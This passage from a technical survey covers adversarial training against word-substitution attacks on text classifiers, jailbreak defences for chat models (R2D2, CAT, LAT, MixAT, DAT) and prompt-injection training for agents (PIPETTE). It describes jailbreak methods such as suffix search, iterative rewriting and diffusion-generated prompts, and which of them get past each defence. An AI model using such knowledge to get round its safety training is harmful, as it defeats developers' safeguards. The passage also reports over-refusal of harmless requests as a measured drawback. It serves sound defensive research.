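| FreeLB | 0.01 | 95.4% | 30.5% | 43.6% |
| FreeLB | 0.1 | 95.5% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| FreeLB | 1 | 94.9% | 45.8% | 42.5% |

Removing the bound gave exactly the same figures as setting it to 1, as we would expect if t · a was already less than 1.

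The wider bound clearly improves PGD, more than doubling its accuracy under TextFooler. FreeLB's results are mixed. Its clean accuracy was lowest at the widest setting and its accuracy under BERT-Attack didn't improve, although Li and colleagues write that clean accuracy and accuracy under attack both rise with the bound. They attacked 1,000 texts, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance, but the 15-point gain under TextFooler is too large for that.

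They then varied the number of steps without a bound. Clean accuracy peaked at five steps for both methods. Accuracy under attack peaked later, at ten steps for PGD and 30 for FreeLB++, and then fell, so a developer has to choose between the best setting for ordinary texts and the best one against attacks. They suggest that too few steps train the classifier on too small a region around each text, so it fails when a stronger attack leaves that region, while too many produce embeddings that no longer resemble the original text and damage the model. FreeLB++ with 30 steps still beat the undefended BERT on both clean accuracy, at 95.1%, and accuracy under TextFooler, at 51.5%, but every weight update takes 30 forward and backward passes.

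A very small bound may make a classifier easier to fool. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, trained BERT with three PGD steps and a bound of 0.003. On long film reviews, TextFooler's success rate rose from 80.6% to 94.7%, and PSO's from 46.4% to 66.2%. But A2T's success rate fell from 59.5% to 43.0%, lower than the 51.1% measured after training on A2T's own altered texts.

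Of the three attacks, A2T sets the strictest limits on how much a substitute may differ from the original word, so training on tiny shifts may protect against a word's near neighbours and little else. That would fit Li and colleagues' results, but it does not explain why the classifier got worse against the looser attacks. Li and colleagues still found a small gain at 0.01, and the two groups used different attack limits, so we do not know the bound at which training starts to do harm.

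### Searching among a word's synonyms

A wider bound includes more real synonyms, but also much that is not a synonym. Two methods from 2021 use a region with a better shape, the convex hull of a word and its synonyms. The hull is the set of all weighted averages of their embeddings, with non-negative weights that add up to 1.

In the two-number example, the hull of "wonderful", "superb" and "terrific" is the triangle with those words at its corners. Weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 give the point (1.14, 0.97), which isn't a word either. The smallest circle centred on "wonderful" that includes both synonyms has about eight times the area of the triangle, and the smallest upright box around all three words has about two and a half times. With hundreds of numbers per embedding, the excess is far greater. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021) argues that balls and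 boxes either leave out real substitutes or include far more space than they need.

*Defense against Synonym Substitution-based Adversarial Attacks via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduces **Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE)**, which does the following for each word in a training text:

1. It collects the word's synonyms and the synonyms of those synonyms.
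2. It draws random weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. The settings give the synonyms of synonyms less weight on average.
3. It replaces the word's embedding with the weighted average.
4. It takes three gradient steps that raise the loss by changing the weights of the average. A softmax function keeps the weights positive and adding up to 1, so the point cannot leave the hull and needs no projection.
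5. It trains the classifier on every point found along the way.

The gradient also passes through the average to every embedding in it, so a word and its synonyms move together during training. To classify a text, the trained model draws 16 random versions of it from the hulls of its words and combines the predictions, which makes DNE partly a form of input randomisation.

Training also covers the synonyms of each word's synonyms because an attacker may replace a word before the classifier sees it. If "terrific" has replaced "wonderful", the classifier draws its random points from the hull of "terrific", and some of the words at that hull's corners may not be synonyms of "wonderful".

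Zhou and colleagues tested DNE against a genetic algorithm attack, which uses a stronger search than the greedy attacks use. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under this attack.

| Model and task | No defence | Trained on altered text | DNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, film reviews | 89.6% / 0.2% | 85.6% / 32.0% | 87.5% / 82.8% |
| Convolutional network, film reviews | 89.9% / 0.1% | 87.0% / 72.0% | 84.4% / 77.8% |
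| LSTM, news items | 92.2% / 11.9% | 92.4% / 78.8% | 92.0% / 89.4% |
| BERT, sentence pairs (SNLI) | 90.5% / 19.9% | 89.4% / 58.2% | 90.1% / 62.7% |

DNE was the most robust in every row, but it lowered the convolutional network's clean accuracy on film reviews by 5.5 points. Zhou and colleagues tested which parts of DNE mattered by removing them one at a time from that network. With every part in place, accuracy under the genetic attack was 75.4% on a separate set of reviews. It fell by 45.0 points without the second ring of synonyms and by 34.6 without the gradient steps. Updating only one embedding at a time reduced it by 12.8 points, and classifying a single random version instead of 16 reduced it by 9.4.

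They also tried using one real word picked at random from the two rings instead of an average, followed by the same adversarial training. Accuracy under the genetic attack was then 54.6%, compared with 78.2% when they drew averages that gave both rings equal weight. Training on points that no text can produce therefore improved robustness more than training on real substitutes, provided the points lay between real words. Clean accuracy was higher with the real words, at 85% compared with 82.4% for the averages.

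*Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* proposes **ASCC** (Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination). ASCC also searches the hull for the weights that raise the loss most, but it adds a term that favours lopsided weights. Weights of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 give a point close to a single word, while three equal weights give a point in the middle of the triangle. The term pushes the search towards the corners, which are the words an attacker can actually choose. In Li and colleagues' tests, ASCC lowered BERT's clean accuracy on film reviews from 92.1% to 87.8%.

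DNE and ASCC use a synonym set to focus training on the directions around a word that an attacker is likely to use. But the hull does not cover misspellings or substitutes missing from the defender's list. In their main experiments, Zhou and colleagues gave the defender the same synonyms as the attacker. When Li and colleagues gave the two sides different lists, accuracy under TextFooler was 16 points lower for DNE and 11 points lower for ASCC than with a shared list. PGD and FreeLB need no list, so this mismatch does not affect them, but recent defences such as *S-GBT* (2026) still rely on one.

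### Why clean accuracy often rises

Adversarial training usually makes image classifiers less accurate on unaltered images. Zhu and colleagues cite losses of up to 10% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet, two standard image collections. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) still treats this loss as a problem to solve, and attributes part of it to features that are hard to learn under adversarial training.

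Training with small perturbations of word embeddings tends to raise clean accuracy. In Altinisik and colleagues' tests, PGD raised BERT's clean accuracy from 93.49% to 93.80% on long film reviews and from 85.27% to 86.59% on short ones. Both classifiers also gained about one point on business reviews, which they had not been trained on. Training on A2T's altered texts lowered all four accuracies by 0.9 to 3.4 points. Yoo and Qi, who developed A2T, reported more favourable results.

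Wrong labels probably account for part of the difference, since a substitute word is much more likely than a tiny shift in an embedding to change a text's meaning. But this explains only why embedding training does no harm, and researchers have offered several ideas about why it helps.

- Zhu and colleagues point to the extra versions of each text. A classifier that gives the same answer for all of them should, in theory, make fewer errors on new texts.
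- *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020) suggests that shifts in embedding space happen to stay closer to natural data than changes to the input itself, and leaves the theory to later work.
- Fine-tuning can also damage the general-purpose representations a model acquired in pre-training. *RanAT4BIE* (2025), on extracting information from biomedical texts, describes adversarial training as a way to limit that damage, but calls the theory incomplete.

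Altinisik and colleagues looked for a cause inside the network. They retrained BERT to label parts of speech, found the neurons most closely tied to each part of speech, and checked whether the words that most strongly activated those neurons belonged to it. For the adjective neurons, 13% of those words were adjectives after ordinary training and 60% were after PGD. They interpret this as a sign that the neurons were more specialised. The evidence is weak because each percentage is based on 15 words or fewer, and the figure for past-tense verbs fell from 100% to zero.

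Recent results support the gain in accuracy, although the most complete ones come from models that score texts instead of labelling them. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained retrievers (which search a large collection for relevant passages), rerankers (which reorder the results) and reward models (which rate a chat model's answers). One PGD step per update lowered the loss on clean text for all three. Average task scores rose from 57.0 to 58.1 for retrievers and from 61.5 to 62.2 for rerankers, and stayed at 63.3 for reward models.

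The same training did little to stop attacks. Tamber and colleagues gave the attacker up to 512 rounds of edits. A gradient-guided token-swapping attack succeeded in 95.3% of cases against the undefended reward model and 92.7% after PGD. Training on token swaps reduced this to 68.3%. PGD also did not reliably protect against sentences inserted into a text. This combination of better accuracy and weak protection is roughly what one would expect from a single step, given Li and colleagues' experiment on the number of steps.

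The gain may not require an adversarial search. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system that has to judge an argument's logic separately from its content. It scored 57.53 both with FreeLB and with a loss term that penalises inconsistent predictions and needs less computation. This is a single comparison on one task, but it was enough for the team to leave FreeLB out of their larger model, where the extra passes would have multiplied the training time.

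## Adversarial training of chat models

Developers want a chat model to refuse harmful requests however users phrase them, and to keep answering harmless ones. Because the model writes free text, adversarial training targets this behaviour rather than a fixed label. It alters the text or embeddings of harmful requests until the model is likely to comply, then trains the model to refuse them.

### From keeping a label to refusing a request

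The classifier methods assume that an alteration leaves the correct label unchanged, so they allow only synonyms or small shifts. Jailbreaks are not limited in this way. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) treats a prompt as a trigger for a harmful reply, and the attack need not preserve the prompt's meaning.

A film review classified as positive or negative has only one wrong label, but a chat model can word a harmful reply in countless ways, and making one of them unlikely leaves all the others. Developers therefore train the model both away from a harmful reply and towards a refusal. Each training example contains a harmful request, a harmful reply to it, and a refusal. The attacker makes that particular harmful reply more likely, rather than making the correct answer less likely as in the min-max objective for classifiers.

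A model that refused every request would pass any test of whether it refuses harmful ones. Developers therefore mix ordinary conversations into the training, and testers measure over-refusal by counting how many harmless requests the model turns down.

The tests use several types of attack. Suffix search uses the model's gradients to choose tokens to add to the end of the request. In iterative rewriting, a second language model repeatedly revises the request. Other attacks use persuasive paraphrases or jailbreaks written by people. The attack success rate here is the share of harmful requests with which the model complies. Because different attacks succeed on different requests, the stricter measure counts the defence as failing on a request if any attack succeeds.

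### R2D2: training on searched text

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense) in *HarmBench*, which also supplies a widely used collection of harmful requests. R2D2 trains on real text found by suffix search. A full search takes about 20 minutes per request for a model with 7 billion parameters on an A100 data-centre GPU, so R2D2 keeps a pool of requests with attack suffixes and improves the suffixes as the model changes, rather than starting each search from scratch.

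1. Start with a pool of 180 harmful requests, each with a suffix.
2. Pick eight at random and run five rounds of suffix search on them against the current weights.
3. Update the weights so that the harmful replies become less likely and a fixed refusal more likely. The same update includes ordinary conversations.
4. Every 50 updates, reset a fifth of the pool, to keep the suffixes varied.

After 500 updates, suffix search succeeded on 5.9% of requests to the model trained with R2D2, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, which had only standard safety training. R2D2 helped less against attacks that differ from suffix search, such as iterative rewriting. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that a developer may need to train on several types of attack.

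### CAT: perturbing the prompt's embeddings

In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) replaced the search over text with gradient steps on embeddings, a method called continuous adversarial training (CAT).

1. Look up the embeddings X of a harmful request.
2. Take ten gradient steps that change X to make the harmful reply more likely. Each token's perturbation must stay within a bound ε of its own, whereas the BERT methods share one bound across the whole text.
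3. Update the weights to lower the loss

log p(h | X + δ) − log p(r | X + δ) − log p(a | u).

Here p is the probability the model gives to a reply, δ is the perturbation, h is the harmful reply, r is the refusal, u is an ordinary prompt and a is its answer. The first term lowers the probability of the harmful reply, the second raises the probability of the refusal, and the third keeps the model answering ordinary prompts.

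Suppose the harmful reply has a probability of 0.20 under the perturbation and the refusal has 0.30. The first two terms of the loss are then −1.61 and +1.20, which add up to −0.41. If an update changes the probabilities to 0.05 and 0.60, the sum falls to −2.48. Reducing the harmful reply's probability further, from 0.05 to 0.0005, would lower the loss by another 4.61, although the reply is already rare. Continuing to lower the loss this way could damage the model, so Xhonneux and colleagues cut a term's influence to a thousandth once it passes a set threshold.

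R2D2 uses −log(1 − p(h)) for the first term, which cannot fall below zero. The same reduction in p(h), from 0.05 to 0.0005, then lowers the term by only 0.05. Xhonneux and colleagues also tried this version, but found no setting that made the model robust while keeping it useful.

The third term pulls the model towards the answers in a collection of ordinary conversations. A developer can instead hold the model close to its own earlier behaviour, by penalising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

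Σ p₀(t) · log(p₀(t) / p(t)),

where p₀(t) is the original model's probability for the next token t and p(t) the current model's. If the original model gave two possible tokens 0.8 and 0.2 and the current one gives each 0.5, the penalty is 0.8 × log 1.6 + 0.2 × log 0.4 = 0.19. It is zero when the two models agree. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, generally got better results with this penalty than with ordinary conversations, and Hu and colleagues later built it into their version of CAT.

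Xhonneux and colleagues also offer a variant called CAPO, which trains without ordinary conversations. It trains the model to prefer the refusal to the harmful reply more strongly than the original model did, by a fixed margin rather than an ever larger one. When they ran CAPO on the small model Gemma without perturbing the embeddings, robustness did not improve, so the gain came from the perturbations, not the extra fine-tuning.

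It is less clear whether CAT protects better than R2D2. In Xhonneux and colleagues' tests on Zephyr-7B, iterative rewriting succeeded on 40% of requests after R2D2 and 10% after CAT. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) tested the released versions of both in *MixAT* and got nearly the reverse, 7.5% after R2D2 and 42.5% after CAT. Each figure comes from 40 requests, and the success rate also depends on which model does the rewriting.

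### How much compute CAT saves

The table combines measurements by Xhonneux and colleagues (first three rows) with cost estimates by Dékány and colleagues, all for models with 7 billion parameters.

| | R2D2 | CAT |
|---|---|---|
| Forward and backward passes to attack one request | 2,570 | 20 |
| Time per weight update | 1,568 s | 3.2 s |
| Passes in the whole training | 165.6 million | 234,000 |
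| Training time | 16 hours on 8 A100s | 6 h 40 min on 2 A100s |
| Estimated cost | $192 | $20 |

Xhonneux and colleagues state that their methods need 299 times less compute than R2D2. That ratio matches the count for CAPO, which took 552,960 passes, but their count for CAT is about 700 times lower than R2D2's. The saving in GPU-hours is much smaller, roughly tenfold, from 128 for R2D2 to 13.

Counting passes exaggerates the difference because it ignores how many passes a GPU can run at once. Sheshadri and colleagues found the same with their method, which perturbs the model's middle layers as well as the embeddings. It needed over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours. The smaller ratios are more useful for budgeting hardware. Even so, $20 is very little to spend on protecting a model of this size.

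### LAT and MixAT

Sheshadri and colleagues build on evidence that fine-tuning tends to suppress harmful abilities rather than remove them. Their method, targeted latent adversarial training (LAT), therefore perturbs activations in the model's middle layers, which represent more abstract features than the embeddings do. They perturb four layers spread through the network, only at prompt positions and with a separate limit on the perturbation's size in each layer. Training again makes harmful replies less likely and refusals more likely.

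Combining LAT with embedding perturbations on Llama-3-8B reduced the success rate of suffix search from 19.7% to 0.9%, compared with 3.9% after refusal training without any attack. Iterative rewriting succeeded 8.9% of the time against the original model, 14.3% after refusal training without any attack, and 3.3% with the combination. The combination also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, from 63.8% to 61.3%.

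MixAT first rewrites the harmful request as a persuasive paraphrase, which takes little compute, and then uses gradient steps to perturb the paraphrase's embeddings. Half the training batches use this combined attack, and the other half perturb only the embeddings of the original request. The paraphrase starts the attack in a part of embedding space that real jailbreaks occupy, and the gradient steps cover the area around it.

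The table gives Dékány and colleagues' results for CAT, which they retrained, and for MixAT. Each cell shows the share of 40 harmful requests on which at least one of seven attacks succeeded, followed by the share of XSTest's 250 questions that the model answered. The XSTest questions sound dangerous but are harmless.

| Model | No defence | CAT | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100% / 98.8% | 67.5% / 50.0% | 15.0% / 74.0% |
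| Llama3-8B | 90.0% / 98.0% | 82.5% / 48.4% | 25.0% / 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% / 99.2% | 92.5% / 52.4% | 15.0% / 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% / 98.8% | 82.5% / 42.0% | 7.5% / 47.2% |

CAT blocked suffix search well, but paraphrases and iterative rewriting still got through. MixAT blocked most of those too, using about the same training resources as CAT or fewer. Alternating between paraphrases and perturbed embeddings, without combining them, left Llama3-8B vulnerable on 37.5% of requests, compared with 25% for MixAT.

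As with classifiers, the altered requests become less useful for training as the model changes. When Dékány and colleagues made all of them in advance against the original model, the any-attack rate on Llama3-8B rose from 25% to 52.5%. MixAT remained most vulnerable to suffix search. Adding suffix search to a tenth of the training examples lowered the any-attack rate to 15% but made training take almost eight times as long.

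### The gap between training prompts and natural language

Hu and colleagues noticed that adversarially trained models could resist an elaborate optimised attack but comply with a simple rewording or translation of the same request. They attribute this to training that minimises the worst-case loss averaged over a small fixed set of prompts, when the developer wants that loss to be low on average over all the harmful prompts people might write. CAT searches thoroughly around each prompt in the set, but no perturbation of a few hundred prompts covers the variety of natural language.

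They therefore distinguish two kinds of weakness. A suffix found using gradients exploits one model's weights and seldom works on others. A natural prompt that tends to precede harmful text in the training data works on many models, because they learned from much the same data. In their tests, such prompts transferred to five other models far more often than suffixes found by search or random edits.

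Hu and colleagues use a diffusion language model, LLaDA-8B, to find natural prompts. A diffusion language model learns to fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, so it can produce a prompt for a given reply. This is hard for an ordinary chat model, which writes from left to right. They give LLaDA-8B a harmful reply and have it fill in requests that might have led to that reply. For each harmful behaviour in the training set, they sample 1,000 candidates and keep the 16 that work best on the model they want to protect, for a total of 1,600 prompts.

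They then run CAT on those prompts with the KL penalty, and call the whole procedure distributional adversarial training (DAT). Like Li and colleagues with FreeLB++, they drop the bound on the perturbation and limit it instead by the number of gradient steps, 20 for Llama3-8B and 40 for Qwen2.5-14B.

A short theorem supports the approach. Suppose that the worst-case loss always lies between −M and M, and that for a typical harmful reply the diffusion model's distribution over prompts, Q, differs from the true one, P, by at most η in total variation. Total variation is half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all prompts x. The two average losses then differ by

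|Σ (P(x) − Q(x)) · loss(x)| ≤ M · Σ |P(x) − Q(x)| ≤ 2Mη.

A better diffusion model therefore makes the training average a closer approximation of the average the developer cares about. However, nobody has measured η for LLaDA, and the practical method departs from the theorem. Keeping only the 16 most effective prompts changes the distribution, and Hu and colleagues removed the loss thresholds that would have helped keep the loss bounded. The evidence that the method works comes from experiments, although the theorem explains why it might.

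The tests used 100 harmful behaviours from a different benchmark. The attack columns give success rates. In "repeated tries", the attacker sends the plain request 1,000 times. The "diffusion prompts" come from the same kind of sampling that DAT uses in training. The last two columns give scores between 0 and 1.

| Model and training | Suffix search | Iterative rewriting | Random edits | Repeated tries | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | XSTest | MMLU |
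|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, none | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 0.660 | 0.638 |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 0.464 | 0.637 |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% | 0.444 | 0.619 |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% | 0.672 | 0.636 |
| MixAT with suffixes | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 0.456 | 0.612 |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 0.536 | 0.644 |
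| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 0.464 | 0.639 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, none | 92% | 45% | 98% | 27% | 99% | 100% | 0.748 | 0.789 |
| CAT | 9% | 14% | 11% | 0% | 92% | 93% | 0.544 | 0.787 |
| MixAT with suffixes | 5% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 75% | 0.388 | 0.778 |
| DAT | 5% | 0% | 2% | 1% | 14% | 18% | 0.464 | 0.773 |

Circuit breakers, a related defence, train the model to divert internal states associated with harmful replies. Their training data included XSTest, so their XSTest score is not comparable with the others.

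Counting a behaviour as a failure if any attack succeeded, CAT failed on 88% of behaviours on Llama3-8B and DAT failed on 36%. Nearly all of that difference comes from the diffusion prompts, the one attack that resembles DAT's training data. DAT did slightly worse than CAT against suffix search. The comparison is therefore convincing evidence that earlier methods left a large vulnerability, but weaker evidence that DAT would resist a new type of attack.

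When Llama3-8B was trained on the diffusion prompts without perturbing their embeddings, random edits succeeded against it 88% of the time, so the method needs both the prompts and the perturbations. The choice of prompts also matters. In a separate comparison with compliance held equal, the model resisted 78% of diffusion attacks after training on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour, and 39% after training on the 16 least effective. Even a single effective prompt per behaviour gave 46%.

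### Reweighting and regularising: WARDEN and ER-CAT

Two other methods from 2026 keep CAT's attack and change the loss. CAT averages the loss over all the harmful requests in a batch, so a few requests on which the model is still weak can disappear in the average. WARDEN, by Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, gives those requests more weight. It replaces the average of the losses L₁, …, Lₙ with

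τ · log( (1/n) · Σ exp(Lᵢ/τ) ),

so that each request's influence on the update is proportional to exp(Lᵢ/τ). With losses of 1, 1 and 4 and τ = 1, the third request gets 91% of the weight. With τ = 10 it gets 40%, close to an equal share. The method adjusts τ during training, either by learning it along with the weights or by solving for the best value at each step.

The formula above is the main part of the solution to a worst-case problem, in which Zhang and colleagues seek a low loss under every reweighting of the training examples within a set KL divergence of equal weights.

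WARDEN cut the average success rate of four types of attack on Mistral-7B from 10.0% to 5.6% when added to CAT, and from 44.1% to 20.6% when added to CAPO. It helped little where the original method already blocked almost all attacks. The tests left out iterative rewriting and diffusion prompts, which had exposed CAT's weaknesses, so they do not show that WARDEN fixes those weaknesses.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, ask why CAT protects against attacks made of text when it trains on embeddings that match no text. They study a simplified transformer that performs linear regression on examples in its prompt, and prove an upper bound on its error when an attacker corrupts some of those examples. The bound falls as the perturbation radius used in training grows.

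The same limit depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how far the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. If it stretches one direction tenfold and shrinks another to a tenth, a perturbation of 0.1 in embedding space corresponds to an input change of 0.01 in the first direction but 1 in the second. Fu and Wang find that robustness is best when no singular value is very large or very small. Their method, ER-CAT, adds the variance of the singular values to CAT's loss to even them out. In tests on six chat models with six jailbreak attacks, it balanced robustness and usefulness better than CAT. The proof covers only the simplified model, so it is only a possible explanation for CAT's success in real models.

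### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal is the clearest drawback of these methods. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the XSTest score of Llama3-8B fell from 0.660 to 0.464 with either CAT or DAT, a relative drop of 30%, while its MMLU score hardly changed. Dékány and colleagues measured a steeper fall for CAT on the same model, from 98.0% to 48.4%. The undefended scores differ so much that the two teams must have run or marked the test differently, but both found a sharp drop in compliance.

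MMLU scores often don't reveal excessive refusals because researchers usually run the benchmark without the chat template, the markers that frame a text as a conversation. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that a model may refuse most requests with the template and still do well without it. MT-Bench, which grades conversations, uses the template. Dékány and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-14B's MT-Bench score fell from 85.3 to 71.8 with CAT and to 62.3 with MixAT, while its MMLU score fell by about one and two points, respectively.

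Some over-refusal comes from the wording of the training data. Zephyr-7B trained with R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?". The harmful requests in training are mostly blunt commands, and the model had apparently learned to refuse commands. In Dékány and colleagues' tests, it answered only 30% of 40 simple, harmless requests phrased as commands, while the released CAT version answered 97.5%. CAT scored much lower on XSTest, so a high score on these simple requests does not rule out over-refusal.

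The result for LAT also depends on the test. Sheshadri and colleagues report that after LAT, Llama-3-8B still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests that GPT-4 wrote to resemble the study's harmful ones. Dékány and colleagues measured 63.6% compliance on XSTest for the released LAT model.

Developers have some control over this trade-off. Hu and colleagues varied the weight of the KL penalty and the number of gradient steps, and found that when DAT kept compliance close to the original model's, it was about as robust as earlier methods at their usual settings. Dékány and colleagues trained only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the original ones, which developers can scale up or down without retraining. On Zephyr-7B, scales between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness with little loss of usefulness, while scales above 1 produced many needless refusals. One version of WARDEN reduced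 the success rate of attacks on Llama-3-8B to 0%, but the model then answered only 65% of the simple harmless requests.

### Agents and prompt injection

When an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) reads an email with a hidden command, it should ignore the command and use the rest of the email to finish the user's task. Refusal is the wrong response to such a prompt injection, because an agent that stops at anything suspicious is safe from the injection but leaves the task unfinished.

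According to *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), developers commonly attack their own agents with automated tools before release and train them on the injections that work. He, Wang and colleagues tested how this training affects ordinary tasks, using injections from two existing generators and two training methods. In the first method, the agent learns to copy the actions it would have taken without the injection. In the second, reinforcement learning rewards it for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection. The table shows the share of 97 ordinary tasks that each agent completed with no attack present.

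| Training | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 40.2% |
| Copying, existing generators | 49.5–53.6% | 15.5–16.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, existing generators | 54.6–60.8% | 25.8–29.9% |
| Copying, PIPETTE's injections | 58.8% | 29.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, PIPETTE's injections | 59.8% | 35.1% |
| Full PIPETTE | 64.9% | 41.2% |

In the worst case, the number of tasks Llama-3.1-8B completed fell from 39 to 15. He and colleagues suggest that training an agent to copy recorded actions fails because the agent gets no feedback once it strays from them. Reinforcement learning does give feedback, but with one score for the whole task, an agent that gave up too early gets the same score as one that obeyed the attacker.

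Training an agent on attacks from a more successful generator can leave it less robust. In one comparison, one generator's attacks succeeded on 69% of the training tasks on Qwen3-4B and another's on 33%. After reinforcement learning, the strongest of three new attacks succeeded on 47.5% of tasks against the agent trained on the first generator's attacks and 27.5% against the agent trained on the second's. The first generator had mostly reworded a few strategies. PIPETTE therefore rewards its generator for finding strategies that differ from those it has already found.

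PIPETTE also changes how the agent learns. The agent first reasons about whether the material contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's task. Training then scores every token the agent writes as

log( p(token | told to ignore the injection) / p(token | told to follow it) ).

A token with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 scores log(0.6/0.2) = log 3 ≈ 1.1, so training encourages it, while a token that fits the attacker's instruction gets a negative score. These scores show which part of the agent's behaviour went wrong. The gains over the untrained agents in the table are only three tasks and one task, so we can safely conclude only that PIPETTE avoids the loss.

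He and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model that OpenAI had already trained to rank instructions from developers and users above text that comes from tools. Two attacks that refine an injection over as many as 250 attempts still succeeded on 50% and 92.5% of 40 tasks. After PIPETTE, the rates fell to 5% and 10%, and the share of ordinary tasks completed went from 50.5% to 49.5%. The attacks used a 4-billion-parameter model and had no instructions tailored to PIPETTE, so a better-equipped attacker would probably succeed more often.

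A developer can also leave the agent unchanged and train a separate classifier to delete malicious sentences before the agent reads them. In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) hardened such a detector by training with paraphrased injections and with perturbed embeddings. The paraphrases worked somewhat better, although they came from a language model that had no access to the detector's outputs. Developers can adjust the balance between security and lost work by changing the share of altered examples in training, and the best balance differed between areas such as banking and travel.

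### Model size and training compute

Larger models are not reliably harder to jailbreak. Mazeika and colleagues compared models of 7 to 70 billion parameters in six families and found no link between size and robustness within a family. Robustness differed widely between families, which suggests that training data and methods matter more than size. Those models had standard safety training, and there is little evidence on adversarially trained ones. Dékány and colleagues tested the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5. After MixAT training, at least one attack succeeded on six of 40 requests with the smaller model and three of 40 with the larger, a difference of only three requests. After training on paraphrases alone, the success rate was higher for the larger model, at 100% compared with 85%.

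Extra training compute helps when it makes the training attacks more varied. Hu and colleagues raised the number of diffusion prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16, and the success rate of diffusion attacks on Llama3-8B fell from 54% to 22%, with no clear change in compliance. On Qwen2.5-14B, adding suffix search to MixAT cut the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded from 15% to 5%, and raised the cost of training from about $30 to $243. R2D2 used far more compute than CAT on a single type of attack, and in Dékány and colleagues' tests at least one attack still succeeded on 77.5% of requests. The largest model in any of these adversarial training experiments has 32 billion parameters, so it is still unknown how the methods behave at the scale of the leading commercial models.

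## Synonym encoding

Synonym encoding uses a lookup table to give synonyms the same code, which removes an attacker's substitutions before the model reads the text, whereas adversarial training leaves them in and trains the model to answer correctly anyway. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2021) developed synonym encoding into a defence for text classifiers, the Synonym Encoding Method (SEM), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*.

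### How SEM assigns codes

SEM starts from a dictionary of the words in the dataset and a counter-fitted vector for each word. A word's neighbours are the k nearest words within a distance d. The standard settings are k = 10 and d = 0.5.

1. Sort the dictionary from the most frequent word to the least frequent.
2. Take the next word. If it already has a code, skip it.
3. If any of its neighbours has a code, give the word the code of the nearest one that does. Otherwise the word becomes its own code.
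4. Give the same code to every neighbour that doesn't have one yet.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every word has a code.
6. Replace each word in the training texts with its code, and train the classifier on them in the usual way. New texts go through the same table.

In an invented example, SEM processes "good", "great" and "superb" in that order, from most to least frequent. "Great" is 0.4 from each of the other two, close enough to be a neighbour of both, but "good" and "superb" are 0.7 apart, which is too far. No neighbour of "good" has a code yet, so SEM makes "good" its own code and assigns the same code to "great". It then skips "great", which already has a code. Finally, it gives "superb" the code of its only neighbour, "great", so "superb" is also encoded as "good" even though the two are not neighbours.

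All three words now reach the classifier as "good". Replacing "great" with "superb" doesn't change the classifier's input, so an attacker can't succeed with this swap, however thoroughly they search. The table also removes a distinction that honest writers make. "A superb film" becomes "a good film", and "good but not great" becomes "good but not good".

The order in which SEM processes words can decide whether two neighbours share a code. If we add "magnificent", which is 0.4 from "superb" and far from the other two words, and it is the rarest of the four, it gets the code "good" because "superb" already has that code. But if SEM processed "magnificent" straight after "good", it would become its own code, and "superb" would get that code too. "Great" and "superb" would then be neighbours with different codes, and an attacker could swap them. Sorting by frequency gives most clusters a common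 word as their code, but it doesn't prevent such splits.

### Why the model needs retraining

The encoder turns one list of words into another, so the classifier can keep its architecture, but its weights must be retrained. A classifier trained on ordinary reviews treats "good" as mild praise and "superb" as strong praise. In encoded text, "good" replaces "superb" and so stands for both. Retraining adjusts the weights to the average meaning of each code.

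The table depends only on the dictionary, the word counts and the vectors, so a developer can build it once and use it with several models. Using it adds almost nothing to training time. Yang, Wang and He (2022), in *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*, found that training BERT on long film reviews took 11 minutes per epoch with or without SEM, compared with 100 minutes with the embedding-based method ASCC.

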